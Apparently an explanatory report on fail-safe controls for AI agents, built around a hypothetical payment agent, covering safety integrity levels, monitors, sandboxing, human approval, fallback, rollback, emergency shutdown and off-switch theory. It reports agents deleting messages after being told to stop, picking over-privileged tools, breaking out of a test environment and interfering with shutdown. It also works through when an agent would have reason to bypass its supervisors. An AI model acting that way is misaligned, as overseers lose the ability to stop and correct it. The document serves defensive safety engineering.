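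The conditions also include the demand rate, which is how often the controls have to act. Suppose the company's trials show that 1 in 1,000 of the agent's instructions is harmful. At 100,000 instructions a year, the controls would have to act 100 times a year.

The company must then decide how many harmful payments it can tolerate. Lundteigen (2026) points out in *Functional Safety* that any limit above zero implies that some harm is acceptable, which makes such decisions uncomfortable. Other industries set limits anyway. Offshore oil and gas operators often tolerate the loss of a main safety function, such as the escape routes, no more than once in 10,000 years. In British practice, operators should also keep reducing a risk that falls between "unacceptable" and "broadly acceptable" until the cost of doing more is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under this rule, a company that had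 met its limit would still be expected to add a cheap check that caught more false payments.

Suppose the payment company settles on at most one harmful payment in ten years, averaged over the long run. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) has a simple formula for this situation, which an automation company reproduces in Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*

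hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

The hazard rate here is the number of harmful payments that get through each year, which must not exceed 0.1. The demand rate is 100 harmful instructions a year. Dividing 0.1 by 100 gives 0.001, so the controls together may miss at most 1 in 1,000 harmful instructions.

That pass mark depends on the demand rate staying the same. If fraudsters discovered the agent and raised the share of harmful instructions from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, controls that still met the pass mark would let through one harmful payment every year instead of one every ten years.

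### Giving each control its share

No control has to achieve 1 in 1,000 alone. In Lundteigen's example, pressure in a tank builds up dangerously once a year, and the operator can tolerate only one accident in 1,000 years. An electronic shutdown system reduces the risk by a factor of 100, and a mechanical relief valve by a further factor of 10. The payment company could likewise require the AI monitor to miss no more than 1 in 100 harmful instructions, and add a conventional program that compares each account number with the supplier register and misses no more than 1 in 10 of those the monitor lets through.

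The spending limit can provide very little of the required risk reduction. If only 10 of the 100 harmful instructions exceed the limit, the other controls still have to handle 90 a year and may miss no more than 1 in 900. The emergency shutdown provides none of the reduction, because it only limits how many bad payments follow the first, so it needs its own pass mark, such as a maximum time to halt.

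The agent's own carefulness doesn't count either, because the company has already included it in the figure of 1 harmful instruction in 1,000. Lundteigen describes a similar rule in the process industries. Analysts give a plant's ordinary control system no credit for preventing an accident that the system itself started, and in other cases they credit it with reducing the risk by a factor of ten at most.

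Multiplying the shares is valid only if the controls fail independently. Suppose the company replaced the register check with a second AI monitor built on the same model as the first. In the worst case, the second would miss everything the first missed, and the pair would let through 1 in 100, or one harmful payment a year. The IEC's formula also requires the controls to be independent of the system they protect. A monitor that shares the agent's model may therefore do worse in use than on a general set of false invoices.

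### Safety integrity levels

The IEC's general standard for electronic safety systems, IEC 61508, sorts requirements like these into four safety integrity levels (SILs). It has one table for controls that face less than one demand a year and another for controls that face more frequent or continuous demand.

| Level | Low demand: probability of failure each time | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
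|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A rate of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour is about one every eleven years. Some industries consider safety integrity level (SIL) 4 unrealistic and don't use it, but many railway signalling functions meet it.

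The payment controls face about 100 demands a year, so the high-demand table applies. Its limits are in failures per hour because a control that breaks will soon meet a demand. If the monitor failed unnoticed, the next harmful instruction would arrive within about four days. One harmful payment in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is slightly too frequent even for SIL 1. Looking up 1 in 1,000 in the low-demand table by mistake would put the same controls on the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, and the company could then claim a far better safety level than it had achieved.

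A SIL also determines how engineers must build the control, because the calculated probability leaves out some kinds of failure, including many design mistakes. At SIL 3 and SIL 4, for instance, the standard highly recommends automated checks for error-prone programming constructs, but it makes no such recommendation at the lower levels. The payment company would be using only the arithmetic, since IEC 61508 mainly covers injury and physical damage.

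### What the standards make of learned components

An AI monitor could not get a SIL certificate today. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and does not permit AI, according to Lundteigen. It is written for systems with a correct specification, a design simple enough to verify fully, and predictable behaviour, all of which are hard to achieve with a learned system.

Engineers once had similar doubts about ordinary software. When programmable controllers arrived in the 1980s, many safety specialists preferred hardwired relays, whose behaviour they could follow. Software faults could stay hidden for years, and the methods for finding them were immature. Industry spent years working out how to use programmable controllers safely before the first edition of IEC 61508 appeared in 1998. AI may follow the same course, although engineers could at least inspect a programmable controller's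 code.

*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), an unaltered Indian edition of the 2024 technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, divides AI technology into three classes. Class I technology can meet existing safety standards. Class II technology cannot fully meet them, but engineers can close the gap with extra methods, such as additional testing. For Class III, no known set of methods would reduce the risk sufficiently. According to the report, deep-learning models are more likely to belong to Class II or III, even if the software libraries underneath them qualify for Class I.

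The report also grades how much the safety function relies on AI, from level A to level D. A monitor that blocks payments by itself would be at level A1, the most demanding. The agent would probably be at level C, which covers AI that affects the safety function indirectly, for instance by changing how often the controls must act. Level D covers AI that has no effect on the safety function because engineers have separated the two, and existing standards apply there whatever the class. At every other level, the scheme assumes that the AI stops learning before it goes into use, so a monitor that kept adjusting itself to new invoices would fall outside the scheme. The company would stay closest to accepted practice by having the conventional register check do as much of the work as it can.

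TR 5469 offers guidance but no binding requirements, which its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes Part 1 as a set of requirements for use alongside existing functional-safety standards. Part 3, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*. Lundteigen's account, revised in July, describes the work as in progress.

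Even new standards can omit relevant models. ISO's guidance on machine learning in medical devices, published in June 2026, excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026).

### Capability thresholds

Most frontier developers instead use capability thresholds to set their limits. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". For biological and chemical risk, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice trying to create a known threat, and Critical if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. According to METR, a High model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. Anthropic also has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2, and the higher one concerns novel weapons.

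A capability threshold determines when a developer must strengthen its controls, but not how well those controls must work. Suppose the payment company's policy said only that an agent able to pay unfamiliar suppliers must have an effective monitor. The company would know when to install a monitor, but not whether the monitor could miss 1 in 10 false invoices or only 1 in 1,000.

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared five leading developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. They found that the frameworks often don't explain why the company chose a threshold, or how a test result relates to the severity and likelihood of harm. They want future standards to require both explanations. But they found the existing standards too abstract and too slow to keep up with frontier AI, whereas the companies' thresholds at least address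 specific dangers.

Partial exceptions include xAI's framework, which METR notes outlines quantitative thresholds, and the EU's Code of Practice, which requires developers to define measurable risk tiers. However, the Code lets developers define those tiers by capability alone and makes risk estimates optional. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds, arguing that they offer flexibility while the understanding of frontier risks is still developing.

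### Numerical targets without an accident record

Microsoft has a point, because a numerical target has to be calculated from data. The payment company can count harmful instructions in a trial, but there are no past catastrophes to count. Carlucci and colleagues argue that the calculation fails at every stage for loss of control. Researchers have no established way of dividing the path to such an event into steps with measurable probabilities, and tests of how models tend to behave are too immature to supply the missing figures. A target of one catastrophe in 10,000 years would then depend on several guesses multiplied together, and a developer eager to release a model could adjust the guesses until it passed.

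Even without an accident record, engineers can estimate a risk if they can break it into measurable parts. Offshore operators don't have 10,000 years of records, but engineers can justify figures on that timescale by combining the failure rates of valves, sensors and other parts that they have observed in large numbers. The risk of cyberattacks can partly be broken down this way, because analysts have a standard catalogue of attack steps and decades of data on real attackers. Carlucci and colleagues accept that this gives numerical estimates some basis, but they see no comparable basis yet for loss of control.

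The case for numerical pass marks is strongest for the controls themselves, because testers can measure how often a monitor misses a harmful action without knowing how often such actions will occur in the world. Showing a miss rate as low as 1 in 1,000 still takes thousands of trials. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using two other measurable properties of agents as evidence in functional-safety analysis: how often they take unsafe actions and whether operators can interrupt them. Developers can fail targets like these, but if they judge for themselves whether a safeguard "sufficiently minimizes" a risk, they can claim that almost any safeguard does.

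A control's miss rate alone doesn't give the total risk, because the risk also rises with the number of attempts. If a misuse filter stops 99 in every 100 attempts, someone who could make 100 independent attempts would have about a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one past it. The target therefore has to specify both the miss rate and the number of attempts.

IEC 61508 suggests a reasonable compromise, since it combines a numerical target with rules on design and working practice for failures that nobody can calculate. A standard for frontier AI could set a maximum miss rate for each control and require a systematic hazard analysis. Where the frequency of a threat is unknown, the developer would have to publish its assumed figure. Others could then challenge that figure and work out how much worse the controls could perform before the risk became intolerable.

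## Fail-safe mechanisms and how they work

A pass mark limits how often a control may miss. The payment company also has to decide what each control does when it acts and what state it leaves the system in. The six main mechanisms are permission limits, isolation, limits on rate or value, approval by a person, fallback to a simpler system, and rollback.

### Permission limits

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that a user or program should get only the access its task requires. An opinion article in Gulf News applies the rule to software that reviews invoices, which doesn't also need permission to release money or change a supplier's bank details. When an agent requests something outside its permission limit, code outside the model refuses the request and nothing changes, which is the safe state.

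A fail-safe limit has to be outside the model because an agent may not follow instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes several levels at which a company can apply least privilege. The company can restrict which tools the agent sees, whether the current step may use a tool, which recipients and amounts the tool accepts, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority the agent can pass to another agent. For payments, restricting the recipient matters most. If the payment tool accepts only accounts in the supplier register, the agent can't pay anyone outside it, though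 it can still pay the wrong supplier.

Permissions are harder to set for an agent than for an ordinary program. As *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) explains, an agent can do many kinds of task, and a user with no security training may have to set its limits. Companies therefore tend to give agents too much access, and agents use it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than they needed over 30 per cent of the time. According to *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), models choose such tools more often after a temporary failure, so an outage at the bank could change which tools the payment agent uses.

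Limits that are too tight also cause trouble, because staff tired of refused payments will ask for wider access. Using an AI model to enforce the limits weakens them. Yan tested a model that sorted tools by their consequences so that a rule such as "never spend money" could block the right ones. On a set with many deliberately ambiguous tools, it missed 14 per cent of those it should have blocked. Sending the uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11 per cent but raised the share of unnecessary interruptions from 4 to 7 per cent. The payment company could not rely on such a model for its register check, which may miss no more than 1 in 10.

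### Isolation

Isolation is always on, so it needs no trigger. The agent runs in a sandbox, a closed environment with restricted access to files and networks, to contain the effects of anything it does wrong. Casper and Mindermann report that Anthropic argues for isolating both files and networks, since a gap in one can undo the protection of the other. OpenAI's coding agents start with network access switched off and can edit only the files in their current workspace.

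A payment agent can't be completely isolated, because it has to read email and instruct the bank. Even if the company closes every other connection, a fraudulent invoice can still arrive by email and the agent can still tell the bank to pay it. Isolation is more effective for models in training, which need less outside access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training frontier models without live internet access, inside sandboxes, virtual machines (simulated computers that keep the work separate from the physical machine) and network barriers. OpenAI made these changes after its agents broke out of a test environment in July, and it concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone.

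### Limits on rate and value

A rate or value limit tracks a quantity, such as payments per hour or dollars per day, and refuses or holds further actions once it reaches a set figure. It doesn't have to check whether any payment is correct. Suppose a company caps each payment its AI agent makes at $10,000. An agent that sends 400 payments a day could still lose the company $4 million in a day. If the company adds a daily cap of $20,000 on payments to accounts registered in the past month, it can lose no more than that each day through new accounts, whatever has gone wrong with the agent. Duplicate payments to old suppliers would need a separate cap.

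These limits usually fail because of the way people set them up. A company that runs ten copies of the agent, each with its own counter, has ten times the exposure it intended. A cap based on a quiet month will stop genuine payments at the end of the year, and someone may then raise it and forget to lower it.

A limit can slow an agent without stopping it. Casper and Mindermann describe a "containment ladder" proposed by IBM, which first slows the agent's use of tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and shuts it down only in critical cases.

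### Approval by a person

When an action can wait, an agent can pause until a person approves it. The safe state is that the action hasn't been taken. Singapore's guidance on agents, which Casper and Mindermann summarise, recommends human approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has marked as off limits. This mechanism fails if the system treats a lack of response as approval, or if the person approves something harmful.

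The second failure seems to be common. Yan asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of these, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. In one group, 34 people had to allow or refuse every action, and they spent an average of eight seconds on each. They allowed 94 per cent of the required actions, but also 40 per cent (96 of 238) of those that went too far. Most of them approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which they may have thought harmless. Without that call, the figure is still about 32 per cent.

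Asking people less often didn't help. Another group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions during the day. They saw about 11 prompts instead of the first group's 18, yet they approved 67 per cent of the excessive requests they saw. Yan treats this comparison as exploratory, partly because each person's own rules determined which requests they saw. People in all the groups said they felt in control.

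The experiment was reported in a single-author preprint and involved no real money. Trained accounts staff might do better, but they would see only about two harmful instructions among 2,000 each week, whereas more than a third of the actions in the experiment were excessive. If the staff let 40 per cent of the harmful instructions through, their approval would reduce harmful payments by a factor of only 2.5.

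Part of the problem is automation bias, a tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, inexperienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent when the suggestion was wrong, and very experienced readers' share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent. The review cautions that the AI was simulated and that the figures can't be applied directly to practice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a separate study that may help explain the effect. When an AI system missed a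 cancer, radiologists looked at the cancer less often and more briefly, and the median share of cancers they found fell from 71 to 39 per cent.

Alarm fatigue occurs when people receive so many warnings that they stop reading them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that a control that sends a reviewer five hundred requests a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because late in the day the reviewer will approve a harmful request by reflex. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt had shown a command without making its effect clear. People usually write such reports after something has gone wrong, so the figures don't show how often approval fails.

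A high approval rate is also only weak evidence that users approve requests without checking them. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites one vendor whose users approved 93 per cent of its coding agent's requests, but most of those requests may have been reasonable. The payment company would do better to require approval for only a few decisions a day, such as first payments to a new account and changes of bank details. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests showing in the approval prompt whether an action can be undone. Given the mammography results, the prompt should probably also show the invoice beside the order without recommending an answer.

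### Falling back to a simpler system

Engineers who build aircraft and robots often want to use a controller that performs well but they can't verify, such as a neural network. The Simplex architecture lets them use it by pairing it with a simple controller that they have verified. Decision logic, which they also verify, checks the machine's state and selects which controller to use. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes logic that switches to the simple controller when the unverified controller's commands may lead to danger, and switches back when the machine is safe and stable.

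The difficult part is deciding when to switch. Take a warehouse robot heading for a wall at its top speed of 2 metres per second. Its brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, so its stopping distance is

speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration) = 2² ÷ (2 × 2) = 1 metre

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. When a robot is half a metre from a wall and heading towards it at full speed, its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but not recoverable because no controller can prevent a collision.

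The logic therefore has to switch while the state is still recoverable. If it checks the robot ten times a second, the robot can travel 0.2 metres between checks, so the logic should brake at 1.2 metres from the wall. In general, engineers shrink the recoverable region by a margin based on how fast the state can change and the time between checks, so that the machine never reaches the original boundary before the next check.

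*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the simple controller and the decision logic both run correctly in every cycle. If they share a computer with the complex controller, an operating system crash removes the protection, possibly when the machine needs it.

Verifying the simple controller in advance can also be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) showed in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that checks during operation can replace this advance verification, so even the backup controller can be a neural network. In one of their case studies, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, yet the architecture provably prevented collisions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes how a system can store its most recently computed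 safe path and switch to it at any time.

### Why a robot suits Simplex better than a software agent

According to *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), the designer of a Simplex system must be able to separate safe states clearly from unsafe ones. This is feasible for a car because a few quantities, such as position and speed, describe most of what matters, they change gradually, and braking nearly always helps. The system calculates every position the car could reach in the next few moments and switches to the safety controller if any of them overlaps an obstacle or a position another vehicle could reach.

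A software agent has none of these advantages. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), which deals with agents that alter cloud computing systems, notes that such safety controllers usually guard continuous motion, whereas an agent makes single, discrete mistakes of meaning. For example, a payment to the wrong supplier has the same format as a payment to the right one, and the money leaves the account at once, so there is no equivalent of the last 1.2 metres in which to brake. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) adds that designers can't list in advance all the ways an agent may fail. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) considers how to adapt the method to language-driven controllers an open question.

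Some researchers have borrowed part of the Simplex design. *GURU* (2026) describes a system of engineering agents that falls back on validated tools, such as collision-avoidance algorithms, in fields that have them. In *ADMITBench* (2026), a language model proposes actions for an industrial plant and an independent evaluator decides whether each is eligible. The paper says this arrangement doesn't inherit Simplex's formal guarantees.

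The payment company could do something similar. Its fallback might be an ordinary program that pays only invoices that match an order to the penny, and only to registered accounts, and leaves the rest for staff. The system could switch to this program whenever the monitor raised more than a set number of alarms in an hour. This works because paying an approved invoice is a narrow job whose rules somebody can write down. Nobody could write a fallback program for an agent whose job is "helping the finance team", or say when the program should take over.

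### Rollback

After a harmful action, a person or a monitor can trigger a rollback, which restores the last state known to be good. Casper and Mindermann describe a proposal from Google Cloud for "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that an operator can reverse each group together. They also recommend saving copies of an agent's memory. If the payment agent had stored a false bank account from a fraudulent invoice, it could repeat the mistake the following week even after the payment was corrected.

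Reversing an action is easiest inside systems the company controls. The company can restore a supplier's record from yesterday's copy, but recovering a completed bank transfer may require another bank's help or the recipient's goodwill. Confidential data that the agent has emailed to a stranger can't be recalled. It makes sense to make some irreversible actions reversible, for example by holding every payment to a new account for 24 hours.

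Even a reversible action can be hard to undo once other work depends on it. If an AI agent wrongly marks an invoice as paid and the company then closes its monthly accounts, correcting the invoice means correcting the accounts too.

### When stopping is unsafe

Stopping the agent may leave a task half done. The Gulf News article notes that staff then have to find out which payment instructions already sent are pending and which are complete. If the agent stops after sending a payment but before recording it, it may pay the invoice again when it restarts.

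The safe state can also become unsafe with time. Holding all payments for a day annoys some suppliers, but after six weeks the company could lose its electricity or insurance. The safe state's specification should therefore include how long the hold may last and who pays urgent bills in the meantime.

Some systems cannot safely be switched off, even for a minute. If an AI system adjusts the air pressure on a hospital ventilator, switching the machine off when the AI fails would leave the patient without air. A ventilator therefore has to be fail-operational, meaning it continues its essential function after a failure, if necessary at a lower level of performance. It might return to settings chosen by a doctor and sound an alarm. Those settings may stop suiting the patient within the hour, so the design also depends on a nurse arriving in time.

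An electricity grid has a similar difficulty, because generation has to match consumption at every moment. If an AI system that schedules power stations shuts down, the stations can follow their last schedule for a while, and local automatic controls can correct small imbalances. By evening, when demand has changed, human operators will need a new schedule.

Fail-operational designs usually need duplicate equipment. Comparing two computers' outputs can reveal a disagreement but not which computer is wrong, so a third is needed for a majority vote. The vote provides little assurance if all three run the same model, so *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends backups that use different algorithms or sensors.

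Fail-operational and fail-safe designs can conflict, because equipment that keeps a system running through failures may also make the system hard to stop when it misbehaves. Engineers can avoid much of this conflict by applying the two designs to different parts of the system. A ventilator, for example, should be fail-operational as a whole, while the AI inside it should be fail-safe, so that anyone on the ward can disconnect the AI and the patient keeps breathing.

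### Testing the mechanisms

The most direct test is fault injection, in which testers deliberately cause a failure and check whether the system reaches its safe state. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* describes it as a long-established way of exposing hidden weaknesses. Testers can replace an AI agent with a short script that sends harmful instructions to a test copy of the system, so they don't have to wait for the agent to make a mistake.

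| Mechanism | What testers do | What counts as passing |
|---|---|---|
| Permission limits | Request payments to unregistered accounts, including while a permitted tool is out of service | The system refuses every request and changes nothing |
| Isolation | Try to reach a test server outside the sandbox | No connection succeeds, and staff receive an alert |
| Rate and value limits | Send many small payments from several copies of the agent at once | The combined total stops at the cap |
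| Approval | Mix known false payments into the staff's queue, and leave one request unanswered | Staff refuse at least the required share, and the unanswered request stays on hold |
| Fallback | Crash the agent, then separately crash the decision logic | The simple program takes over within the time limit; without the decision logic, no payment leaves |
| Rollback | Interrupt a batch halfway, reverse it and restart | The records agree with the bank's, and no invoice is paid twice |

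Scripted tests may be too weak to check isolation. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to reach the live internet from inside its research systems, which tests the barriers against the capabilities they have to contain.

Each test should also include ordinary tasks, because a permission limit that refused every payment would pass the test in the first row. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongful refusals, delay and the burden on users alongside the share of attacks stopped.

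Fault injection misses some errors when the faulty part is a language model. Testers can cut a cable or corrupt a file much as a real failure would, but an agent's errors often arise from its reasoning, and a test script contains only the errors that somebody thought of. Adding real mistakes from trials and daily use can make the scripts more realistic.

The length of a test also matters, especially for fail-operational systems. Disconnecting the AI from a test ventilator for ten seconds shows a hospital that the backup starts. To find out whether the backup is adequate, the hospital would have to leave the AI disconnected for as long as a repair takes, on a night shift with the usual number of nurses.

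## Emergency shutdown

An emergency shutdown has to stop every copy of an agent or model, often before anyone knows what has gone wrong. Its scope is wider than that of a spending cap, which applies to one payment at a time, or a fallback program, which replaces one agent. The payment company's staff would use it when the monitor and the limits had failed, or when staff could no longer tell whether those controls had failed.

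### What the shutdown has to reach

In August 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published guidance on AI agents. It recommends keeping an emergency shutdown that can rapidly "pull the plug", according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. The guidance has no legal force, and ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* describes it as a blog post that followed a report from the AI Security Institute. According to the guidance, ending the agent's own program may not be enough. Gulf News explains that staff may also have to restrict network access and cut the links between the agent and the infrastructure that runs its model.

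An agent has parts in several places. For example, a program on a payment company's server reads invoices and contacts a bank, but the model that interprets the invoices probably runs on the developer's computers. The company may run several copies of the program, and the bank may hold a queue of instructions from all of them.

| What to stop | How staff stop it | What may continue if they miss it |
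|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | End the program and block automatic restarts | The agent keeps working, or starts again overnight |
| Its credentials | Cancel its keys to the email, supplier records and bank | Another program with the same keys can still pay |
| Its network access | Close its connections at the firewall | The agent can still reach outside services |
| The model service | Refuse the agent's requests to the model | Other agents keep acting on the model's output |
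| Every other copy | Work through a register of copies and scheduled jobs | Copies that nobody listed keep paying |
| Actions already sent | Freeze the payment queue and ask the bank to recall payments | Money leaves after the agent has stopped |

If every copy of the agent sends its payment instructions to the bank through one gateway, closing that gateway stops payments from all of them, including copies that nobody remembered to list. The agent can still email suppliers or change their records, so staff have to complete the rest of the shutdown.

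Some of the NCSC's other recommendations would make a shutdown easier. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to deny network connections by default where possible and permit only those the agent needs. Staff would then have fewer connections to close. The NCSC also wants each action to be traceable to a specific system or user. If each copy of an agent has its own credentials, staff can see which one sent a payment and cancel only that copy's access.

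DIGIT describes the NCSC's four-level scale for network restrictions. At the top level, the agent has no external network access and the organisation hosts the model itself, so the organisation could stop everything without asking anyone. The payment company can't reach that level because its agent needs to connect to the bank. If the company rents the model, it can stop only its own use. The developer can halt the model for all its customers, but Gulf News points out that this control doesn't automatically cover copies that other organisations run independently.

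If a stop signal doesn't arrive, the agent keeps running. Railway engineers avoided this weakness with the falling signal arm. The payment company could avoid it by having its gateway accept instructions only from copies of the agent with a permit less than 30 seconds old. Staff would stop the agent by ceasing to issue permits, and a copy that had lost contact with the company would be unable to pay within 30 seconds. However, a fault in the permit system would also halt every payment, so suppliers would sometimes wait for payment unnecessarily.

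### How many payments get out

Suppose the agent works in batches and its copies together send 20 instructions a minute. If a stop takes three minutes to reach every copy, the agent can send

20 × 3 = 60

more instructions after someone has pressed the button. That is the worst case, in which every copy carries on until the end. If the copies dropped out steadily over the three minutes, the total would be about 30. A company that could tolerate only 10 would need a full stop within 30 seconds, which the short-lived permits would provide.

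The delay before anyone presses the button can matter more than the time the shutdown takes. According to Gulf News, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is that staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In that time the payment agent could send 600 instructions, more than the 400 it handles in a normal day. The payment company would do better to pause first and investigate afterwards, because holding payments for half an hour costs it almost nothing.

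A queue outside the agent's control can also make the late instructions harmless. If every instruction waits there for ten minutes, and the shutdown freezes the queue immediately, none of the 60 reaches the bank. The freeze also stops the 200 instructions that the agent sent in the ten minutes before the shutdown order.

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American brokerage, sent millions of unintended share orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against it, the firm had no procedures to guide staff when serious problems developed. While trying to fix the fault, staff removed new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse.

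### Whether a system has reason to accept a stop

Unlike closing a valve, shutting down a system that learns from the results of its actions may change how it behaves next time, because the shutdown changes those results. Two theoretical papers describe conditions under which such a system would have no reason to resist shutdown.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) describes how interruptions can distort reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In its example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors or earn more by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. If a completed trip outside earns 10 points, sorting earns 6, and it rains half the time, trips outside average 5 points because interrupted trips earn nothing. The robot therefore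 learns to stay indoors and avoid the more valuable job, although the person only wanted to keep it dry.

Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't affect what it eventually learns. In the long run, it behaves as though nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that some learning methods already have this property. One of them, Q-learning, values a step by assuming that the best available action will follow. Leaving out the discount that these methods usually apply to later rewards, the rule is

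value of a step = reward for the step + value of the best next action

Once the robot is outdoors, its best next action is to fetch the box, so it values the trip at 10 points even if people often cut the trip short. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action that actually followed, so it values the trip at the average, 5 points, and the robot stays indoors. Orseau and Armstrong showed that a small change to Sarsa removes this bias.

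"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proves that people can interrupt some learning systems without teaching them to avoid interruptions. The proof requires the system to keep exploring, so people can't interrupt it so often that it never completes a task. It also covers only particular learning methods. Developers generally train language-model agents in other ways, so they can't assume that the result applies to those agents. Even a system that hasn't learned to avoid interruptions might work out that a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task.

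*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) models a system that can reason about its own off switch. A robot is considering an action whose value to a person is *u*, which the robot doesn't know for certain. The robot aims only to do what is best for that person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide. The person knows *u*, and allows the action if *u* is positive or switches the robot off if *u* is negative.

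Acting at once is worth the average of *u*, written E[*u*], and switching off is worth zero. Waiting is worth E[max(*u*, 0)], because the person prevents all the bad outcomes. The central result is

E[max(*u*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*u*], 0)

Waiting is therefore never worse than the better of the other two choices. It is strictly better if the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative.

Suppose the payment agent assigns a 90 per cent probability to an invoice being genuine. Paying a genuine invoice is worth $100 to the company, and paying a false one costs it $500. Paying at once is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 500 = $40 on average. Letting staff decide is worth 0.9 × 100 = $90 on average, because they stop the false payments. An agent whose only objective was to serve the company's interests would leave the decision to staff.

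However, real staff make mistakes. At the approval rates in Yan's experiment (94 per cent of required actions, 40 per cent of excessive ones), waiting would be worth 0.9 × 0.94 × 100 − 0.1 × 0.4 × 500 = $64.60, which is still more than the $40 from paying at once. But if the agent were 99 per cent sure that the invoice was genuine, paying at once would be worth $94 and waiting only about $91. An agent that trusts its own judgement enough, and doubts its supervisors' enough, has a reason to bypass them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that a robot's incentive to defer depends on how uncertain it is and how rational the person is.

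The robot also needs the right kind of uncertainty. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Ryan Carey, 2018) showed that a system may ignore an instruction to shut down if its designers give it a mistaken model of what people want.

Nobody has shown that today's language models meet the assumptions of either paper. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have interfered with attempts to shut them down in some published tests. The theory may help developers train future systems that accept shutdown more readily, but for now a shutdown has to work without the model's cooperation.

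### Drills

A technician can verify a shutdown by pressing the button and checking that the agent halts as specified. To validate it, the company has to find out whether its staff can stop the live system in time, without advance notice, on an ordinary working day.

If the company announces a drill in advance, the right people will be at their desks with the shutdown procedure open. An unannounced drill also tests whether anyone notices the alarm, understands it and feels authorized to act. A few people must still know beforehand, including a contact at the bank and someone who can call off the drill. The company can start the drill with a script that sends marked false instructions, which the gateway is set never to release.

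Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at 10.00. The person on duty answers at 10.04, gets a manager's approval and orders the stop at 10.07. The last copy of the system halts at 10.10. If the system sends 20 instructions a minute, it sends 140 before the order and 60 after it. A faster switch could prevent at most the last 60. The company would gain more by letting the person on duty order a stop without a manager's approval.

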